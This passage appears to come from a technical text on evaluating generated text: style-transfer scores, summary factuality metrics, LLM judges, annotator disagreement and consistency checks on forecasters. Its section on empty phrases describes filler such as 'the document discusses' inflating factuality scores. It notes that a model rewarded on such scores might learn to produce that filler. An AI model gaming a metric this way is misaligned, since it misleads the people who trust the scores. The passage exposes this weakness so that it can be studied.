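Before 2018, the most common automatic evaluation of style transfer measured only whether the output was in the new style, as judged by a classifier trained on texts in both styles. In *Unsupervised Evaluation Metrics and Learning Criteria for Non-Parallel Textual Transfer*, Pang and Gimpel (2018) tracked this score during the training of a system meant to turn negative restaurant reviews into positive ones. Given "the host that walked us to the table and left without a word", an early version produced "the food is the best and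 the food is the", which had a style score of 0.87. The output of a much later version still mentioned the host and the table but scored only 0.58. Anyone choosing between them by style score alone would have picked the early version, even though its output kept none of the original content.

Pang and Gimpel therefore added scores for similarity of meaning and fluency. They measured fluency by *perplexity*, which is low when a language model can easily predict the text. This test also has a trivial solution, because a meaningless string of common words is easy to predict, so they penalized texts with unusually low perplexity.

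Two years later, *Reformulating Unsupervised Style Transfer as Paraphrase Generation* (Krishna, Wieting and Iyyer, 2020) surveyed 23 papers on style transfer. Only 10 evaluated fluency, and only 5 combined their scores into a single number. The paper describes how easily a system can pass two of the tests for style, content and fluency while failing the third. A system that copies its input keeps the content and is fluent, but does not change the style. One that outputs "Wherefore art thou Romeo?" for every input is fluent and Shakespearean, but loses the content. An ungrammatical jumble can have the right style and content without being fluent.

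Like the linearity and neighbour tests for remainders, each of the three criteria rules out trivial solutions that would pass the others, but there is no proof that only good rewrites pass all three. Krishna and colleagues' own system, STRAP, turned a sentence about a machine made of little straws of carbon into the tweet "Machine made of straw." The tweet is readable, in the right style and close to the original in wording, so its automatic similarity score might well be high despite the error.

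### Averages over a whole test set

Suppose a system receives ten sentences, copies five of them and answers the other five with a stock line in the new style. If each criterion is scored 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the ten outputs average 0.5 for style, 0.5 for content and 1.0 for fluency. The overall average is 0.67, even though none of the outputs is a successful rewrite.

A second system might rewrite five sentences perfectly and answer the other five with fluent remarks that have the wrong style and the wrong content. Its averages would also be 0.5, 0.5 and 1.0. These three averages show only that between 0 and 50 per cent of outputs meet every criterion.

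Krishna and colleagues built a system like the first one. When changing between formal and informal English, it copied its input 40 per cent of the time and otherwise returned a random sentence in the target style. They compared it with two earlier systems, UNMT and DLSM, and with STRAP, which paraphrases a sentence to remove its style and then rewrites the paraphrase in the target style. All scores are out of 100.

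| System | Style | Content | Fluency | Geometric mean of the three averages | Average of per-sentence products |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy or random sentence | 58.9 | 38.9 | 89.1 | 58.9 | 7.3 |
| UNMT (2019) | 78.5 | 49.1 | 52.5 | 58.7 | 20.0 |
| DLSM (2020) | 78.0 | 47.7 | 53.7 | 58.5 | 18.6 |
| STRAP | 67.7 | 72.5 | 90.4 | 76.3 | 45.5 |

The geometric mean is the cube root of the product of the three averages. The system that never attempts a rewrite beats UNMT and DLSM on this measure. Its lead is larger with a plain average, at 62.3 against 60.0 and 59.8. On a second dataset, of Shakespearean and modern English, its geometric mean beats only UNMT's.

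The last column shows the paper's remedy, which is to combine the criteria for each sentence before averaging over the set X of test sentences:

J = (1/|X|) Σ ACC(x) · SIM(x) · FL(x)

ACC(x) is 1 if the classifier labels the output for sentence x as being in the new style and 0 otherwise, FL(x) is 1 if the output is fluent and 0 otherwise, and SIM(x) is a graded score for similarity of meaning. An output's score is therefore SIM(x) if it passes both the style and fluency tests, and 0 if it fails either. Copies almost always fail the style test and random sentences have low similarity, so the trivial system drops to last place on both datasets.

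Human ratings support part of this ranking. When people judged content and fluency, STRAP's joint score for formality was 41.3, compared with 7.3 for UNMT and 10.0 for DLSM. The classifier still judged style, because Krishna and colleagues thought untrained raters could not identify the styles reliably.

Scoring each sentence separately does not help if one then averages its three scores. The ten outputs in the first example would each score 0.67, and so would the whole set. Addition gives the same total in any order, so separate scoring helps only if the scores are combined by a rule that does not let a high score on one criterion offset a low score on another.

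### Rules for combining scores

A stock sentence might score 1.0 for style, 0.2 for content and 0.9 for fluency, while another output might score 0.7 on all three.

| Rule | (1.0, 0.2, 0.9) | (0.7, 0.7, 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| All must reach 0.6 | fail | pass |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Product | 0.18 | 0.343 |
| Minimum | 0.2 | 0.7 |

If every score is either 1 or 0, taking the product, taking the minimum and requiring all criteria to pass are equivalent. Each gives 1 only to an output that meets every criterion, as necessary conditions require. But the average gives partial credit to an output that fails one criterion.

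The rules give different results once scores are graded rather than pass/fail. With an average, a gain of 0.1 on style makes up for a loss of 0.1 on content. With a product, doubling one score makes up for halving another, but nothing makes up for a zero. With a minimum, only the lowest score counts, so (0.7, 0.7, 0.7) and (1.0, 0.7, 1.0) get the same result. Requiring every criterion to pass needs a threshold for each one and ignores how far a score is above or below it. At a threshold of 0.8, both outputs in the table would fail.

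One can also read the scores as probabilities that the output meets each criterion. If the criteria are independent, the product is the probability that it meets all three. Without that assumption, this probability is at most the minimum and at least the sum of the three scores minus 2, which puts it between 0.1 and 0.2 for the first output and between 0.1 and 0.7 for the second. The minimum is thus the most favourable reading of the evidence. The second output is more likely than the first to meet all three criteria only if its possible failures overlap enough.

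Averaging the scores makes sense when they are noisy measurements of the same quality, because their errors partly cancel. If failing any one criterion is enough to reject an output, an unreliable test will reject good outputs. The choice between these rules matters even more when developers use the combined score as a reward.

Multiplication also assumes that a low score means failure, which is not true of every metric. In Pang and Gimpel's example, the early output about food still scored 0.65 for similarity to a sentence about a host. Before multiplying, Pang and Gimpel subtracted 63 points from the style score and 71 from the similarity score, both out of 100, and set negative results to zero. Both outputs then score zero, the early one because of its content and the late one because of its style. They fitted these thresholds to people's choices of the better output in 300 pairs, and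 suggested that users with other priorities set their own.

The per-sentence product has since become common in this field. *So Different Yet So Alike! Constrained Unsupervised Text Style Transfer* (2022) adopted it from Krishna and colleagues. A 2025 competition in detoxification (rewriting abusive sentences in neutral language) ranked entrants by a similar product, and *The Tatoxa System for Text Detoxification in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) still uses that formula for Tatar.

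However, a good rule for combining scores cannot make up for a flawed score. *Mind the Style Gap* (2025) argues that similarity between the source and the rewrite is the wrong measure of preserved content because it ignores the change in style. A polite version of an insult has to differ from the insult, but only a copy gets the maximum score. According to *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (2025), the competition reduced this problem by giving similarity to the input a weight of 0.4 and similarity to a human-written rewrite a weight of 0.6. Fluency scores can also penalize a correct change in style. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (2025) notes that perplexity may fail when the target style is unlike the language model's training text, which would lower the score of good Shakespearean English.

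*Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (2025) compared three joint scores for detoxification with human joint scores in nine languages. The older set of metrics agreed least with people in every language. A new set of three metrics agreed best in five languages, and a set of two agreed best in the other four. One of those two, a metric developed for translation, seems to capture both fluency and content. Three criteria may therefore amount to fewer than three separate tests, which makes an output that wrongly passes one more likely to wrongly pass another.

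### Pairs that block each other's trivial solutions

Some evaluations use just two criteria, chosen so that the easy way to meet one fails the other. *TruthfulQA* (2021), a benchmark of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods, counts an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false. A model that replies "No comment" to every question, even those it could have answered correctly, would be perfectly truthful by this definition, so the benchmark also assesses whether answers are informative.

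The instructions for raters in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) show that an answer can be truthful without being informative, or informative without being truthful. When a model is asked what happens if you smash a mirror, "7 years of bad luck" is informative but not truthful, and "I am not sure" is truthful but not informative. The instructions also count a bare "No" as both truthful and informative when it matches the trusted answer, so a model that always says no would still pass both tests on every such question.

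Work on creativity pairs variety with usefulness. Tan, Choy and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks*, note that a model may produce varied ideas that are incoherent or irrelevant, so they also have LLM judges assess whether the solution fulfils the task. They deliberately separate exploring ideas from settling on one, measuring variety across ten candidate continuations at each step and usefulness on one final solution built from the most probable continuations. A model could therefore do well on both measures with nine useless ideas at every step and a conventional answer at the end, much as the copying system did well on averages.

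The second pair is fidelity and coverage. Zangari and Picca (2026), in *A Semiotics-Aware Framework for Evaluating Fidelity and Coverage in Natural Language Generation*, compare how two writers describe the same term, such as "Venus", which may be a goddess, a planet or an astrological symbol. Their method hides each mention of the term and of the things associated with it, then records what a language model trained to guess missing words predicts for each gap. This turns each text into a set of points. Fidelity is the share of the evaluated writer's points that lie close to at least one of the reference writer's points, and coverage is the share of the reference writer's points that lie close to at least one of the evaluated writer's. A writer who mentions only the planet can have high fidelity and low coverage, and one who lists every conceivable meaning can have the reverse.

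The two scores changed as intended in a controlled test with a reference of four paragraphs on three senses of a term. Adding paragraphs on further senses lowered fidelity and left coverage high, while removing paragraphs lowered coverage and left fidelity high. Zangari and Picca then compared seven small models with Wikipedia at several settings of *temperature*, which controls how random a model's word choice is. Tiny-Aya, at the highest temperature, had a fidelity of 0.49 and a coverage of 0.04. Phi-4, at a moderate temperature, had 0.29 and 0.24. Both pairs average 0.265, but the paper uses the harmonic mean (twice the product divided by the sum), which is 0.07 for Tiny-Aya and 0.26 for Phi-4.

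It is less certain whether the scores match what readers would call faithful and complete. Zangari and Picca compared them with ratings from three LLMs and found rank correlations of 0.67 for fidelity and 0.53 for coverage, but they have not yet tested them against human judgement.

Coverage is in principle the criterion that the care-home summary fails. But any short summary leaves out most of its source, so a summary can be faithful without high coverage of the whole report. It does have to cover the facts on which the conclusion depends. A score that weights every point of the reference equally would count the falls in the comparison homes no more heavily than any other detail.

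## Comparisons with human judgement: metrics for factual summaries

Researchers have done many meta-evaluations of metrics for the *factuality* of summaries. In most of this work, a summary is factual if it states only what its source supports. The council officer needs more than this, but even this takes a person a long time to check, so researchers have built many metrics as proxies for it.

Metrics raise the same problem as the summaries they score. A metric is valid if its scores track factuality, but its users cannot check this directly for every kind of summary. They instead list conditions that any valid metric must meet, and trust a metric that meets them all. This list is a battery of necessary tests, and a metric can pass them all without tracking factuality.

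### Five conditions for a valid metric

Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2020) proposed five necessary conditions in *GO FIGURE*. M(D, S) is the score a metric gives to summary S of document D.

- *Boundedness:* M(D, random) ≤ M(D, S) ≤ M(D, reference), where "random" is a summary picked at random from the collection and "reference" is the human-written summary of D.
- *Sensitivity:* the score falls as the number of factual errors rises.
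- *Robustness:* it does so for every type of factual error.
- *Generality:* the other conditions hold for different kinds of text.
- *Human correlation:* the score correlates with human judgements of factuality.

The paper applied the upper bound to copies of a reference summary with errors added, where it holds because the reference is at least as factual as those copies. But a model may write a summary that is more factual than the reference, and a valid metric should then score it above the bound.

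To test the first four conditions, the researchers took 500 documents with reference summaries from each of three collections: XSUM (one-sentence summaries of BBC news), CNN/DailyMail (longer news summaries) and SAMSUM (summaries of written conversations). A program then injected one, two or three errors into each reference. Some errors changed an entity, for example by making the Irish prime minister French or replacing "she" with "he". Others negated a verb or replaced an adjective with its opposite. The program could not always find something to change, so XSUM summaries meant to have three entity errors had 1.61 on average.

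Two of the ten metrics are versions of SummaQA, which generates questions from the source and tries to answer them from the summary. FEQA generates questions from the summary and answers them from the source. Two versions of BLANC measure how much a summary helps a language model guess missing words in the source. ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-3 count shared words, word pairs and word triples, and ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that occur in the same order in both texts. BERTScore compares words using numerical representations of their meaning in context.

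The table gives average scores for four of these metrics on XSUM. The last column comes from a separate test on 250 real summaries written by the model T5. It shows the correlation between each metric's score and the number of errors found by hand, so a valid metric should have a clearly negative value.

| Metric | Random summary | Reference | Up to 3 entity errors | Up to 3 other errors | Correlation with errors in real summaries |
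|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEQA | 1.18 | 27.87 | 15.81 | 26.06 | 0.04 |
| SummaQA-F1 | 0.26 | 4.48 | 3.13 | 4.14 | −0.12 |
| BERTScore | 80.08 | 83.76 | 83.21 | 83.26 | −0.17 |
| ROUGE-L | 4.94 | 9.32 | 9.10 | 9.55 | 0.07 |

For injected errors, the correlation between the number of errors and the average score was −1.00, the best possible value, for both FEQA and BERTScore. But it was calculated from only three averages, one for each number of errors, so any metric whose average falls in roughly equal steps gets close to −1, however small the steps are. Three entity errors lowered BERTScore by 0.55 points, about 15 per cent of the difference between the scores of a reference summary and a random one.

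On real summaries, FEQA had no detectable correlation with the number of errors, and BERTScore had a weak one that disappeared on SAMSUM (0.03). Of the 20 correlations that Gabriel and colleagues calculated for the two collections, only two were statistically significant and in the right direction. One likely reason is that an injected error changes only one thing in a summary, so even a slight response shows up in the average. Real summaries also differ in length, topic and wording, and a metric that responds more to those differences than to errors will rank the summaries badly.

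The injected errors were more useful for ruling metrics out, as expected of necessary conditions. ROUGE-L rose as the non-entity errors accumulated, and its correlation with human judgement also had the wrong sign on real XSUM summaries. The paper illustrates the problem with a 21-word sentence that begins "Scotland's renewable energy output increased by 45%". Changing "increased" to "decreased" reverses the meaning, but the score is unaffected because the other 20 words stay in the same order and ROUGE-L weights all words equally. The score may have risen because negating a verb often adds words such as "did" and "not", which a long article probably contains.

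A larger comparison soon confirmed that the metrics of that time were weak. In *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021) had three people label each sentence of 2,250 news summaries. A version of BERTScore had the highest correlation with these labels, at 0.27, and FEQA had a correlation of 0.00.

These figures control for the summarising system and the collection, because pooling all the summaries can make a useless metric look good. Suppose one system copies whole sentences and another writes freely and makes more mistakes. A metric that only detects copying will then correlate with factuality across the pooled summaries, but it will not help in choosing between two summaries by the same system. FEQA showed this pattern, as its correlation nearly vanished within each system's output.

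### Stress tests for shortcuts

Later metrics agree better with human labels, but they may do so by using superficial cues. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) tested six of them for reliance on such cues. QuestEval generates and answers questions, and SummaC-Conv uses a model that predicts whether one sentence follows from another. UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck are models trained to score texts. The sixth is an LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini, prompted to rate how consistent a summary is with its source.

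The researchers trained a small neural network to predict human labels from features that require no real understanding, such as the share of names in the summary that also occur in the source. They counted a summary as easy if the network classified it correctly and with confidence, hard if the network was confidently wrong, and medium otherwise. All six metrics did best on the easy summaries and clearly worse on the hard ones, as would be expected if they relied partly on the same features. Errors in the human labels could also contribute to this gap. If a label is wrong, the network may be counted as confidently wrong when its prediction is in fact correct. Mislabelled summaries would then collect among the hard cases and lower every metric's result, even that of a perfect metric.

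The next test avoids this problem by comparing versions of the same summary. Ramprasad and Wallace took summaries with known errors, each paired with a version in which a person had corrected the errors and changed as little else as possible. They also had a GPT-4 model rewrite the summaries in ways meant to preserve their factuality, such as paraphrasing them or simplifying long sentences. A valid metric's score should rise after a correction and stay the same after a harmless edit.

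QuestEval's scores barely changed when errors were corrected. MiniCheck and UniEval often gave a lower score when a negation changed the wording but not the meaning, as when "mistakenly believed" was changed to "did not realize" and a second "not" was added later in the sentence. Adding an irrelevant sentence from the source raised most scores, often by as much as a correction did, even though the original error remained. Only GPT-4o-mini consistently distinguished corrections from harmless edits. The researchers checked only a sample of the edits meant to be harmless, so some may have introduced errors.

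A year later, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, applied similar edits to summaries of science fiction stories, legal judgments and groups of computer science papers. None of the six metrics they tested was consistently stable. Scores from a newer and larger MiniCheck changed little under most edits, but it still had trouble with negations that kept the meaning the same, especially in legal texts. UniEval failed on these negations in all three fields. The metrics were also less reliable for sentences that resembled many parts of the source, such as a general claim that condenses a whole document.

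### Raising a score with empty phrases

If a metric responds to superficial cues, someone can add those cues on purpose. Ramprasad and Wallace searched the highest-scoring summaries for unusually common word pairs and arrived at the phrase "the document discusses". They also tried a sentence asserting that the summary agrees with the document, which, like the phrase, contains no information about the source.

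When these filler phrases were submitted instead of a summary, they scored on average over 0.2 points higher than the real summaries on SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck, whose scores run from 0 to 1. Adding them to the end of a summary raised its score by 0.1 to 0.15 points, about as much as correcting its errors and often more than switching from a small model such as Llama-7B to a large one such as GPT-4. A company could therefore climb a leaderboard with filler, and a developer who used such a score as a reward might train a model to produce it.

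The paper's individual examples, chosen for their large effects, suggest how this happens:

| Metric | Summary alone | Phrase alone | Summary with phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 0.005 | 0.98 | 0.49 |
| UniEval | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| AlignScore | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.85 |

For MiniCheck and UniEval, the combined score is the average of the other two scores. As with style, content and fluency, averaging lets a good part make up for a bad one. If a summary's score were instead the minimum over its sentences, adding a phrase could never raise it. In the other two examples, the score rises by more than averaging would explain, so changing how sentence scores are combined might not be enough to fix those metrics.

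Taking the minimum sentence score would also produce more false alarms. If a metric wrongly flagged 10 per cent of supported sentences, and these errors were independent, it would reject 57 per cent of fully factual eight-sentence summaries.

### Current LLM judges

The empty phrases had little effect on GPT-4o-mini, which is a reason to prefer an LLM judge. But a judge may compare a summary with what it learned in training instead of with the source. To test this, Ramprasad and Wallace paired facts from Wikipedia with real articles, and false variants of those facts with articles rewritten to support them. The judge scored a supported and an unsupported summary against each article.

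With real articles, GPT-4o-mini gave the unsupported summary the higher score in 0.2 per cent of cases. With rewritten articles, where the unsupported summary was true in the real world, it did so in 3.1 per cent. The error is still rare, but it affects the documents that readers most need summarised faithfully, such as a report that overturns an accepted view.

The effect can be much larger when the judge receives only a short reference answer. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave 13 LLM judges a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and told them to mark the candidate against the reference. They then replaced the reference with a wrong answer of the same type. On a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5 to 49.8 per cent. A judge that ignored the reference and marked by its own correct knowledge would score 0, and one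 that rejected every candidate would score 50. The judges lost accuracy mainly by rejecting candidates that matched the wrong reference.

The drop almost disappeared when the new reference was an answer the judge itself treated as correct, so the judges were able to follow the instructions. More detailed instructions and requests to reason step by step did not solve the problem, nor did larger model size alone. But GPT-5 fell only from 97.6 to 95.3 per cent. Qwen-3-30B fell from 98.6 to 49.3, while the version that reasons before it answers fell from 99.0 to 85.2. The weakness therefore persists in many judges but was small in the best one tested. The experiment used short answers, often with absurd replacements, so its figures do not carry over to summaries. With plausible replacements, GPT-4o still scored 77.1 per cent on the science questions.

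Other errors depend on what the evaluator shows the judge. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, by Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) of the company Hosho, describes a system that received three passages and a question about the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. It answered that the passages did not allow an estimate. A judge given only this answer found nothing wrong in any of three runs. When it was also given the passages, it pointed out that one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

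Kumar and colleagues tested judges with and without the source on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of texts labelled as supported or unsupported by a source. They used *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of unsupported texts a judge flags and the share of supported texts it accepts, so chance is 0.5. Three judges whose prices differed by a factor of 10 or more scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Giving a judge the right document may therefore be the cheapest way to improve it.

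Even with the source, a single judge is a modest test. A judge that correctly classified 78 per cent of both the council's 600 faithful summaries and its 400 unfaithful ones would accept 468 faithful and 88 unfaithful summaries, a precision of 84 per cent. At 58 per cent accuracy, roughly the level without a source, precision would be 67 per cent, little better than the 60 per cent with no check.

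Giving the judge a correct reference summary alongside the source article made it worse on news. The reference removed 82 per cent of the gain that the article had brought in precision, the share of flagged errors that are real. An article can have many good summaries, so a correct statement may look like a mistake because the reference omits it. A reference did help on questions with a single answer.

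With only the most relevant 11 per cent of the source, the judge found 98 per cent of the errors that it found with the whole source. This reduces the amount of text the judge has to read when checking long documents, but it works because the selected passages are close to what the output states. A judge that saw only the passages nearest to the four sentences of the care-home summary might never see page 112. Most of the theoretical predictions that Kumar and colleagues fixed in advance failed, so their measurements deserve more weight than the theory of regulation they use to explain the results.

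LLM judges can detect omissions well if the question is specific enough. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025) had ten models vote on whether clinical summaries contained particular facts, and compared the result with the majority vote of seven physicians. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the models scored 0.81, against 0.67 for a single physician. On summaries from a second system, the models scored 0.75. The uncertainty ranges for the 0.81 and the 0.67 overlap, so it is safer to conclude only that the ten models were no worse than one physician at this task. As with *COVERAGE-TRACE*, someone first has to decide which facts to look for.

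Researchers now apply judges to far more text than people could label. *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026) used a judge based on DeepSeek-V3.2 to assess 8,400 summaries from 28 models, after comparing the judge with human labels on 120 summaries. Two other LLM judges ranked the models similarly. This agreement is good evidence that the ranking does not depend on the choice of judge, but weaker evidence that the judges are right, because they may make the same mistakes. It is also little evidence of accuracy on single summaries, since random mistakes largely cancel in an average over 300 summaries per model.

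### The limits of human labels

All these comparisons treat human labels as correct, but people disagree about factuality and make mistakes. In *GO FIGURE*, three expert annotators labelled the same 30 summaries, and their agreement was only 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One of the in-house experts labelled the remaining summaries alone. Some of the weak correlations on real summaries may therefore reflect unreliable labels as well as poor metrics.

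Some disagreements have no right resolution, because annotators differ in what they know. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, give the example of an article which said that the golfer Jack Nicklaus in 1963 became the youngest person to wear a green jacket. A summary said that he had won the Masters. An annotator who knows that the Masters winner receives a green jacket would call the sentence supported, while one who doesn't would find no evidence for it.

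Ding and colleagues put such sentences in a separate category, for statements that follow from the source only with outside knowledge. About 9 per cent of the 2,044 sentences they labelled were in this category. About 6 per cent of GPT-5's sentences were unfaithful, so how a benchmark treats the borderline sentences can affect a metric's result as much as the clear errors do.

*FaithBench* (2024) also reports low agreement among annotators on two of its labels: "benign", for unsupported statements that are true anyway, and "questionable", for statements whose classification is unclear. It found that automatic detectors were right only about 50 per cent of the time. This result is weaker evidence about ordinary summaries than it seems, because *FaithBench* uses articles whose summaries detectors often disagreed about, as *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025)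 explains. If half the detectors accept a summary and half reject it, their average accuracy on it is 50 per cent, whatever the correct label is.

Wrong labels can change which metric appears to be best. For *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) collected 1,749 items from 14 benchmarks and had four LLMs check them. They then used further LLM judgements to select 344 cases in which a model disagreed with the human label and its reasoning seemed sound. Human reviewers concluded that the model was wrong in 68 of these cases, the original label was wrong in 117, and the item was ambiguous in 159.

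After the researchers corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous items, MiniCheck fell from second to fifth place among nine models. OpenAI's o1, which had been just behind it, rose to second. MiniCheck had ranked higher partly because of the ambiguous items, where it matched the original labels more often than any other model. The correction is also biased. The researchers looked for wrong labels only where an LLM disagreed with the label, so mistakes that people and LLMs share remain in the data. They did exclude the four LLMs used in this search from the ranking.

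Annotators may also apply a looser standard than the benchmark's definition. If a summary is faithful only when every sentence is, a single unsupported sentence makes it unfaithful. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, suspected that people who give one label to a whole summary accept it when most of it is right. They had five LLMs score each sentence of the summaries in four benchmarks, then compared the benchmark's label for each summary with its lowest sentence score and its average sentence score. The average correlated better with the label for all five LLMs on two benchmarks and for three of the five on the other two.

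This could simply mean that the LLMs made mistakes, since a single false alarm changes the minimum completely but the average only a little. The paper proves that such mistakes cannot explain the result if they are rare enough, and a manual check of 492 sentences found that they were. Ding and colleagues list ChatGPT, not people, as the annotator of HaluEval, one of the two benchmarks with the clearest results, so the evidence against human annotators comes mainly from the other, AggreFact-Other. There, all five LLMs flagged at least one sentence in 40 per cent of the summaries labelled faithful, compared with only 2 per cent on AggreFact-CNN. A reviewer confirmed 22 of 28 flagged sentences from AggreFact-Other as real errors.

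If human labels follow the average across a summary's sentences, a metric that averages over sentences will agree with them better than one that applies the definition strictly. But averaging also lets an irrelevant sentence or an empty phrase raise the score. Choosing metrics by their agreement with human labels can therefore favour those that are easiest to manipulate.

In a pilot for FRANK, annotators agreed more when they labelled single sentences than when they rated whole summaries. With sentence labels, the majority of three crowd workers agreed with an expert at 0.86 on the same kind of scale, though on only 20 summaries. But a single sentence can still contain several claims. On two further datasets with human labels for sentences, Zhang, Feng and Zhou again found that the labels followed the average of the claims more closely than the minimum, and some sentences that people had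 marked as faithful contained an unsupported claim.

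## Consistency checks where no right answer is available

An evaluator can test a model's forecasts before the outcomes are known by asking it several related questions and checking whether the answers are consistent. Suppose the council officer asks a model how likely it is that local care homes will record fewer than 400 falls next year, and it answers 70 per cent. In a separate conversation she asks how likely it is that they will record 400 or more, and it answers 45 per cent. The two probabilities must add up to 100 per cent, but these add up to 115, so she can tell that at least one is wrong without knowing the right probabilities.

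Fluri and colleagues give this kind of test, a form of metamorphic testing, a general definition. A *consistency check* consists of two relations, P and Q, that people can verify. If the inputs x₁, x₂, … stand in relation P, then the right answers, although unknown, must stand in relation Q. A model f is consistent with respect to P and Q if, for all inputs,

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

In the officer's case, P holds when one question is the negation of the other, and Q holds when two probabilities add up to 1.

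A violation proves that at least one answer is wrong, though it does not show which. It also puts a lower limit on the error. Whatever the right probabilities are, the officer's two answers miss them by a combined total of at least 15 percentage points, so at least one answer is off by 7.5 points or more. Similarly, if a model contradicts itself on 10 per cent of yes/no questions when someone rephrases them, at least 5 per cent of its answers are wrong. Consistent answers put no upper limit on the error. If the model had answered 70 and 30 per cent, the right figures could still be 10 and 90.

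### Chess positions and legal decisions

Fluri and colleagues tested an open-source chess program, Leela Chess Zero. Leela rates a position between −1, a certain loss for the player to move, and 1, a certain win. The rules of chess supply four checks that a beginner can understand:

- *Board transformations:* if there are no pawns and no one can castle, rotating or reflecting the board should not change the rating.
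- *Position mirroring:* swapping the two players' positions should not change it either.
- *Forced moves:* if a player has only one legal move, the rating should be the same before and after it.
- *Recommended moves:* playing the move that Leela considers best should leave its rating about the same.

| Check | Positions | Ratings differ by more than 0.05 | By more than 0.25 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
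| Board transformations | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended moves | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced moves | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Position mirroring | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

How often Leela fails depends heavily on the tolerance. Leela examines a limited number of continuations, so small differences are expected. But 0.09 per cent of 200,000 positions is about 180, and in each at least one rating was wrong by more than 0.25. Some errors affect play. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68 per cent chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to zero, because the move let White force mate.

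These figures come from random samples. The researchers also used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters positions and keeps those with the largest inconsistencies. With a stronger setting of Leela, the algorithm raised the share of positions with a difference above 0.75 to 0.09 per cent, from 0.01 per cent under random sampling. It found fewer differences above 0.05 than random sampling (about 9 per cent against 15), so it was better only at finding serious failures. Giving Leela eight times as much search reduced the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6, which suggests that stronger play is associated with greater consistency.

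The legal experiments also found more failures when the researchers chose their inputs deliberately. One model predicted whether a case involved a human rights violation. Paraphrasing a random fact rarely changed its prediction, but paraphrasing the fact it weighted most heavily reversed half of its "no violation" predictions. In another experiment, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail. For 78 of 1,560 suspects (5 per cent), it refused bail on the actual criminal record but granted it on a worse one. The rate may be this low because each case consisted of a few simple facts, to which a model can easily apply a fixed rule. A model that refused bail to everyone would always pass this check.

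### Forecasts and guaranteed profits

Once the outcomes of forecasts are known, their consistency can be compared with their accuracy, which was not possible for individual chess and bail decisions. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested eight language models, with and without step-by-step reasoning, on questions about events that had already happened but were too recent to appear in the models' training data. They took 242 questions from forecasting websites and 1,000 that a language model had written from news articles. A program then generated related questions, such as the negation of each one, and a model filtered out those that lacked the intended logical relation.

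A strict check would fail almost every forecaster, since a model may answer 48 per cent one time and 50 per cent the next. The researchers therefore measured inconsistency by the profit a bettor could make from it. They treated each forecast as the price in a betting market, where a bettor who moves the price of an event from p to p′ receives ln p′ − ln p dollars if the event happens and ln(1 − p′) − ln(1 − p) if it does not. The *arbitrage measure* is the largest profit a bettor can guarantee.

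Suppose a forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.5 and its negation 0.6. The bettor moves these prices to p and 1 − p. The total profit is then

- ln(p/0.5) + ln(p/0.4) = ln(p²/0.2) if the event happens
- ln((1 − p)/0.5) + ln((1 − p)/0.6) = ln((1 − p)²/0.3) if it does not.

The guaranteed profit is the smaller of the two profits, so the bettor does best by making them equal, which happens at p ≈ 0.4495. Both are then about 0.01, or one cent. Paleka and colleagues counted any set of forecasts with a guaranteed profit of at least 0.01 as a failure. The same gap gives a larger guaranteed profit when the forecasts are near 0 or 1. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss a total of 1 by 0.1, but their guaranteed profit is about 0.057.

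By this standard, OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed the negation check on 58 per cent of the website questions. To test whether such failures indicate poor forecasts, the researchers compared each forecaster's average violation with its *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25. The table shows the ten checks and the correlation between violations and Brier scores. F(A) is the forecast for event A. The last column applies the formulas to a forecaster that always answers 50 per cent.

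| Check | Condition | Correlation, website questions | Correlation, news questions | Always 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | F(A) + F(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 | passes |
| Paraphrase | F(A) = F(B) if A and B mean the same | 0.57 | 0.13 | passes |
| Consequence | F(A) ≤ F(B) if A implies B | 0.51 | 0.21 | passes |
| And-or | F(A) + F(B) = F(A or B) + F(A and B) | 0.20 | 0.02 | passes |
| And | F(A and B) is at least F(A) + F(B) − 1 and at most the smaller of F(A) and F(B) | 0.68 | 0.54 | passes |
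| Or | F(A or B) is at least the larger of F(A) and F(B) and at most their sum | 0.14 | −0.24 | passes |
| But | F(A or B) = F(A) + F(B but not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 | fails |
| Conditional | F(A) · F(B given A) = F(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 | fails |
| Double conditional | F(A) · F(B given A) · F(C given A and B) = F(A and B and C) | 0.78 | 0.75 | fails |
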